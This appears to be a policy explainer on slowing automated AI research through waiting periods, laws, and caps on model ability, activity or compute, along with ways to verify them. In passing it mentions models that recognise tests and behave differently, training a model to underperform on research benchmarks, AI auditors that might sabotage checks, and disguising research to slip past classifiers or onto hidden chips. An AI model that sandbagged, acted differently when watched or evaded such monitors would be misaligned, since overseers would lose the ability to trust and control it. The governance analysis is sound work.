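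A waiting period doesn't require the judgement that a gate does, since an inspector has to know only the date and which model did the work. But it lets a dangerous model through on day 61 unless somebody decides to extend it, which requires the same judgement as a gate. Leicht would combine speed limits, gates and input limits in sequence.

### What binds companies now

No known law requires these companies to wait before using a model for research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating internal use, but it doesn't restrict what the models may do. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They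 must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of that risk, by default every three months.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on similar tools, mainly published safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic supported both laws, along with a transparency bill in Illinois, before it decided that transparency was no longer enough.

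The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on general-purpose models when they are placed on the market. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research agent that helps build a commercial model fits this description badly, but a company could argue that customers never depend on the agent itself.

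Amodei cites the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* as support for steps like embedded evaluators. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it in late September. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) says the companies will police themselves.

The companies' own frameworks set very different thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" level at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" level required either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would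 halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. The two companies measure progress differently, but a company that had doubled its pace could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's "Critical" level.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold. Twenty days later Amodei announced several measures, which he calls voluntary first steps towards his proposed framework:

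- **A 14-day wait** before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).
- **A delay of at least six weeks** to pre-training of the next model, now due in January 2027. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic will use the time to raise its security standards, having found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.
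- **A later start for internal use** of a frontier model, and the transfer of technical staff to alignment and security, with 100 more to follow. This comes from Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, a Romanian report based on one by Politico.

The shortest proposed delay may slow progress the most. Lifland estimates that the six-week pre-training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. A 14-day wait before using a model for capability research, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay progress by about two weeks. Lifland also sees value in practising this now, so that companies learn how to keep a model out of capability research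 before anyone requires them to do it for longer.

### Whether rivals would wait

A company that waits alone loses time to its competitors. Amodei proposes legally requiring all frontier companies in the United States to wait, but this would not cover Chinese companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and keep American dominance.

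While American companies slow down, Amodei would hold China back through measures such as chip export controls, protection against model theft and steps to prevent distillation. Leicht expects that Congress and the White House may soon be willing to constrain progress even without a deal, because the American lead is large enough.

Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the many years of slowdown that he believes safety requires, so he wants an immediate pause in research to allow time for a deal with China. These positions are compatible with regard to the wait, because a six-month lead would survive a rule that causes a two-month delay but would be useless for a ten-year slowdown. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a big difference, while Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make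 superintelligent AI safe.

### Safety work and who sets the rules

A slowdown could also slow safety research, which increasingly depends on capable agents. The waiting period largely avoids this problem, because companies could use the newest model only for safety work during its first two or three months. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, whereas they can learn a lot from current models. If he is right, safety researchers would gain more from time with an existing model now than they would have then, but only if companies gave them the staff and chips to use it.

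Others distrust the people making the proposal. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning using regulation to burden smaller competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion column, reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want to regulate models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, when frontier models use about 10^27. A start-up that adapted an open model above that threshold would then have to follow all the rules.

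The framework Anthropic published in June would have exempted most start-ups, since it covered only companies that also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on research. But the exemption helps start-ups only if the final bill includes it. Any fixed threshold loosens as software improves, which is a reason to set it low that has nothing to do with competitors.

Anthropic's lobbying record in Washington is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have enacted none of them, Common Dreams reports. That draft, from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. The November essay instead proposes a broad power to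 block models and a federal law that states can exceed. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, and suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking the company to support it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-policing by the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the first essay. This is a strong objection to voluntary measures, which a company can abandon when they become expensive, but a weaker one to a waiting period written into law and checked by an agency.

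Even under a law, much of the evidence would come from the companies. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real liability, which they expect would make chief executives check their own companies more carefully, since they would be signing the reports. The remaining risks they list include deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, but Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed how little of what evaluators learn may reach the public.

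### Whether a wait is worth having

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are far too short. He argues that the outline would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace, and that it would let the industry get dangerously close to the full self-improvement Amodei opposes. Lifland's figures support the first claim, since a delay of about two months would leave most of an acceleration intact. Sanders and Casar want to stop the most capable systems altogether, and Casar responded to the second essay by pointing to their bill.

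Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has studied how well agents do open-ended research, expects less acceleration. In a Substack post, he argues that once AI does every task a person can specify, people will still do the work between tasks, and their pace will limit overall progress. He considers this bottleneck essential for keeping control, as long as people are involved at enough points to oversee the process. People could lose that control if a company closed the loop by removing them entirely, and he thinks closed loops are a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or definitions of superintelligence.

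A waiting period is one way to keep the loop open, but it guarantees only a delay. A company could let the 60 days pass without anyone studying the new model, then hand it the whole research programme on day 61. The wait would have to be used for work under Amodei's other principles, such as the risk assessment he would require before internal use. If that work found a problem, the agency would also need a reason to extend the wait and the legal power to do so quickly.

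Leicht wants these details settled soon because he expects fast progress or further incidents to frighten politicians into acting. If no workable method of slowing down is ready by then, he thinks they will turn to crude ones, such as shutting a laboratory or ordering companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control of AI, has said that doing so would require a cap on the rate of progress and that he doesn't know a good way to set one.

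## Capping ability, activity or compute

When a waiting period ends, the company may use its model for anything. A more lasting rule could limit ability, activity or compute. A cap on ability would keep models from becoming good enough to do AI research. A limit on activity would let capable models run but forbid them from doing that research. A cap on compute would limit the share of a company's chips used to make AI more capable. Inspectors would have to measure something different under each rule, and their mistakes would have different consequences.

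### Limiting what models can do

Scher lists several measures that would limit ability, starting with the 5 per cent cap on code in a new model's training data. A model trained on little code should be worse at the programming that research requires. Inspectors would need one method to establish which data the developer used and another to separate the code from other text. Researchers have proposed methods for the first step, but Scher thinks they need more work before inspectors can use them.

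A percentage cap on code in the training data is a loose limit for a large model. If a developer trains on ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), a 5 per cent cap allows 500 billion tokens of code. The model can also learn a lot about AI research from textbooks and papers, which the rule doesn't count as code.

Scher would therefore also cap scores on benchmarks of AI research ability. Examiners would test the finished model, fine-tune it on research tasks and try other ways of drawing out hidden ability, to see how good it could become if others developed it further.

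Governments could also require chips to run only approved models. Scher thinks this makes more sense than banning particular models or allowing any model below a certain size, because it is hard to rule out that an unfamiliar model can do research. To get a model approved, a developer might filter research material out of its training data, make it unlearn its research knowledge or train it to refuse research tasks. None of these methods is robust yet. Each chip would also have to prove which model it was running, which is difficult because companies keep the details of their chips and software private. The closest precedent is the copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record.

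A list of approved models has no effect on chips that inspectors can't see, so Scher would also have developers secure the weights of capable models.

No test can yet put an upper bound on what a model could do, which weakens both the benchmark ceiling and the approved list. A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the examiners set it up badly, or that it recognised the test and behaved differently. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell, about half the time, that they were testing it.

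A developer might also train a model to do badly on research tests so that it stays below the ceiling. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that examiners would probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. These checks may catch a dishonest developer, but they don't help if someone later finds better scaffolding for a model that passed honestly.

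OpenAI has suggested another way to measure progress, according to *AI #197*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. The company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The published series might show regulators how fast models are improving in general, but it doesn't identify the level at which a model becomes able to do research.

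A cap on new models also leaves existing ones in use. Anthropic's staff already rely on research agents, and less capable agents are available to anyone. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, and most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. An ability cap could therefore stop the best models from improving, but AI research still wouldn't need as many human experts as it once did.

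### Limiting what models do

Under a limit on activity, customers could keep using a capable model for everything except prohibited research. The most direct check is to run classifiers on all inference to flag prompts, tool use and output that look like restricted research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to catch other prohibited uses, so Scher expects that adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover all inference would be much harder. Users or agents could also disguise research as permitted work, much as people already get past other classifiers.

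Because running a model takes relatively few chips, Scher thinks inference classifiers would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every cluster that could run a capable model.

Automated code review would monitor organisations instead of chips. An AI system would screen all the code at companies likely to do restricted research, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to be confident that the review was complete and that the system was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check.

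Reading agents' transcripts closely can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's use of AI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis at OpenAI's prices, or about $300 a transcript, and its staff still worried that the AI might have reported the evidence incorrectly. Routine screening would be much shallower, but it would have to cover every session at a company that runs agents all day.

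The third check is to examine training runs for new methods. Developers would submit the code for any run on a monitored cluster, or any run above a certain size, and reviewers would check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This can work even if the research itself goes undetected. Someone who found a better training method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, and large clusters are the easiest to monitor, so reviewers would see the method there.

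The check can't stop anyone from training with a new method on the hidden chips. It is also weaker at limiting improvements in data, because a company can train a better model on better text without changing its training code. This gap is serious because Patel and Han found that, since 2019, better data had improved small models more than better recipes had. Scher suggests limiting the amount of machine-generated training data, the models that may produce it or the subjects it may cover. He expects that even defining a prohibited data improvement would be difficult.

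Inspectors may be able to detect prohibited training from a GPU's electric current, without reading any content. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a GPU drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unusual. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When he mixed training with inference on the same chip, a continuous monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

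The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held on each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate a rate. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised the alarm for nearly all idle time, which made the failure obvious. When the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without warning.

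An electrical current sensor could detect most research experiments, because they are training runs. But a research agent that reads results and writes code uses inference, which this monitor permits. Someone would still have to look at what an agent reads and writes to tell whether it is designing training methods or answering customers.

The main privacy problem with an activity limit is that a classifier on all inference reads everything people write to an AI system, including medical questions and political opinions. Scher warns that governments could also misuse such tools to suppress legitimate research. He would automate the monitoring and involve a person only when something needs a closer look.

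*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more elaborate safeguard. Taps on the data centre's network would record its traffic, and a separate auditing environment would analyse the recording and release only a report in a format agreed by both sides. The inspecting country needs the report to be accurate and the inspected country needs nothing else to be revealed, so both could check the environment by repeating the computations and guarding the equipment.

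### Limiting the chips that research may use

A compute cap would allow research but limit the share of chips used for it. Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026, the most detailed version, has companies account for their chips in four steps and then caps one line of the accounts.

In the first step, the company enters every job in a database, with the chip hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also includes the code, the datasets, and pointers to the agent that started the job and to any jobs and agents the job started. An auditor could follow these pointers through a long chain of agents. For inference, the entry gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

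Next, the company converts its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because of spare chips, breakdowns or newly delivered machines, so that the total covers all its chips. A large idle share would need explaining.

The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks, on the share of compute that goes to each use. It would also give the method behind the figures, the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. In the fourth step, the outside auditor verifies the report.

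Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an invented company. Without a cap, 66 per cent of its compute improves capabilities, and with one, the share falls to 20 per cent. Most of the chips this frees go to customers:

| Use of chips | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
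| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen don't think the four basic steps would be enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would have much more reason to cheat once the figures limited what they could do. They worry most about companies using compute outside their own accounts and labelling capability research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

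A 6 per cent error matters more under a smaller cap if it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute. A company that reports using 20 per cent for research could really be using 26 per cent, almost a third more than it declared. Under a 5 per cent cap, the same error could more than double the research.

Capping research at a fixed share of compute also lets it grow as total compute grows. In the example, the cap cuts capability compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has, its capability compute would return to the pre-cap level after one year. If software also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would recover in about six months. The company would still be behind where it would have been without the cap. In a country that had stopped adding chips, software gains alone would take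 about 13 months to make up the difference.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement.

Capping research compute has an advantage over delaying large training runs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if governments only delay the runs, researchers will keep finding better methods not yet used at full scale. Progress would then come in a burst when a government approved the next run, and in the meantime another country could steal the methods.

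### Avoiding the line between safety and capability

Other compute proposals try to avoid judging each research project. AI Futures Project would set minimum shares instead of a cap. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety projects. If it used those projects for capability research, it would pay for the chips and share the benefit with every competitor, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the projects also improved capabilities.

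Publication might also make the safety research less relevant to a company's real models, because the company wouldn't want to test safety methods on its best unreleased code if it had to publish that code. AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5 per cent and raise it only if the research seemed useful and didn't speed up capabilities much. The customer floor also needs extra rules, because a company could pay a customer to generate training data on the chips that customer rents. AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy data that outside AI systems generated, and not to train on what their customers write.

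An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, proposes a hard cap on all compute for research and development as its first restriction. Enforcing such a cap would not require separating safety research from capability research, but safety teams would have to compete for the same limited chips.

A country that capped research compute could also lose ground to rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that American companies would lose part of their lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so giving up a large share of compute sets a company back less than it seems. Chinese companies also learn a lot from American ones. They are six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind without that learning.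 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If both countries now use the same share for research and only the United States cut its research compute 3.3-fold, it would still have about five times as much as China.

### One country under each rule

Suppose a country has 10,000 declared H100s and 1,000 hidden ones. Its companies use research agents, and the operators of the hidden chips have downloaded a capable open model. Suppose also that imperfect activity checks miss research on 1 per cent of declared chips, and that the compute cap is 20 per cent, with an error of 6 per cent of all declared compute. The table shows how many chips could do automated research under each rule.

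| Rule | Declared chips, if the checks work | Declared chips, if the checks fall short | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | Up to 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Activity | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Compute | 2,000 | 2,600 | 1,000 |

The ability cap can fail completely. If one approved model turns out to be a good researcher, every declared chip can run it to do research without breaking the rule. The activity limit fails by a larger margin the more research its checks miss. The compute cap deliberately allows much more research than the other two rules, but a mistake in it adds only a limited amount more.

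The three limits also affect human researchers differently. Under the ability cap, they could keep using all 10,000 declared chips for experiments, so progress could continue at a human pace. An activity limit might or might not cover their work, depending on its wording. Under the compute cap, people and agents would share 2,000 chips.

None of the three rules limits the hidden chips, which do a larger share of the country's automated research as the rules on declared chips get stricter. They do at most about a third of it under the compute cap, and would do all of it under a perfect ban on activity. If software became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the hidden chips could do work that would have taken 9,000 chips at the start.

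### How the three compare

| | Ability | Activity | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Benchmark scores, code in the training data, models on the approved list | Flagged sessions, prohibited code, new training methods | Chip hours spent on each purpose |
| What they may miss | Abilities that tests don't draw out, and copies of models that are already public | Disguised work, better data, and anything on unmonitored chips | Mislabelled jobs and chips outside the accounts |
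| Cost to legitimate work | Future models are worse at coding and perhaps at science | Software reads private use, and false alarms interrupt permitted work | Companies do less research, including safety work that also improves capabilities |
| Whether software progress weakens the limit | Only indirectly, when better scaffolding makes an approved model more capable | The ban stays the same, but inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters | Yes, because the same chips do more research each year |

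The main advantage of limiting ability or activity is that a compute cap weakens as the same number of chips can do more each year. But a ceiling on ability holds only if examiners retest approved models whenever somebody finds a better way to use them, and a limit on activity holds only if governments can find smaller clusters as they become useful.

The limits also slow progress at different times. AI Futures Project considers a long deployment lag, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research. Compared with its compute floors, this rule would allow faster progress while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong, which the project considers the more dangerous period. A fixed share of compute delays progress mostly early on, when extra time is less useful to safety researchers because the models that help them are weaker.

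### Which limits work together

Activity checks and compute accounts strengthen each other most directly. The accounts assign every chip hour to a job, and classifiers and code reviews test whether each job is labeled truthfully. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on research requires auditors to verify both that the chips they can see do what the company claims and that the company isn't using others. Even a rule about which model may do research fails if the company can run the forbidden model on chips outside the accounts.

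*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says an agreement would probably not work if inspectors checked only summary figures, such as the split between training and inference. In Dean and Larsen's example, a report that customers used 51 per cent of a company's compute would be accurate even if one of those customers was doing research for the company.

An ability limit would reduce the monitoring that an activity limit needs. If most chips ran only models clearly too weak for research, inspectors could read much less of what people write and concentrate on the few places where capable models run. The activity checks would in turn catch some of the mistakes in the list of approved models. For example, a model that examiners had judged harmless might produce a new training algorithm, and a code review could flag the algorithm.

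Ability tests can also reveal possible cheating on a compute cap. If a company's models improve faster than its declared research could explain, Scher considers this a reason to look for undeclared work but not proof of it, because nobody can accurately predict how much a given amount of research should improve a model. AI Futures Project would use the same measurements to adjust the compute floors, so that rapid software progress would tighten the limit.

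IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* combines these limits differently. It proposes that experts specify which automated research activities would pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company passed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and talent from those activities to work such as inference and new applications. This avoids the drawbacks of a cap until there is evidence of danger. However, the cap would arrive when research was already moving fast, and no one could enforce it unless the two-week reports existed by then.

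A covert automated project needs both a capable model and chips that nobody monitors, so the useful combination against hidden chips is to secure model weights and search for the chips. The novelty check on large training runs would also help by confining the project's discoveries to its own chips. But each capable model that a developer releases to the public makes securing weights less effective, and the search for chips has to make up for it.

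### How soon inspectors could use them

Governments could apply some of these limits to their own companies soon. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already slow frontier development with little preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. That would stop frontier training, although people could still make inference more efficient. A government can send auditors into its own companies, interview their staff and prosecute executives who lie.

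Rival countries can't rely on any of that. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to analyse private data. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

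Koopmanschap and Barten include the same fallback in their scheme. If monitoring leaves doubt about what a chip is doing, inspectors would have the operator switch it off and keep checking that it stays off. This works for limits on ability, activity or compute, since a chip without power does no research, but it also ends all legitimate work on that chip. With better verification, governments could allow more of the chips back on.
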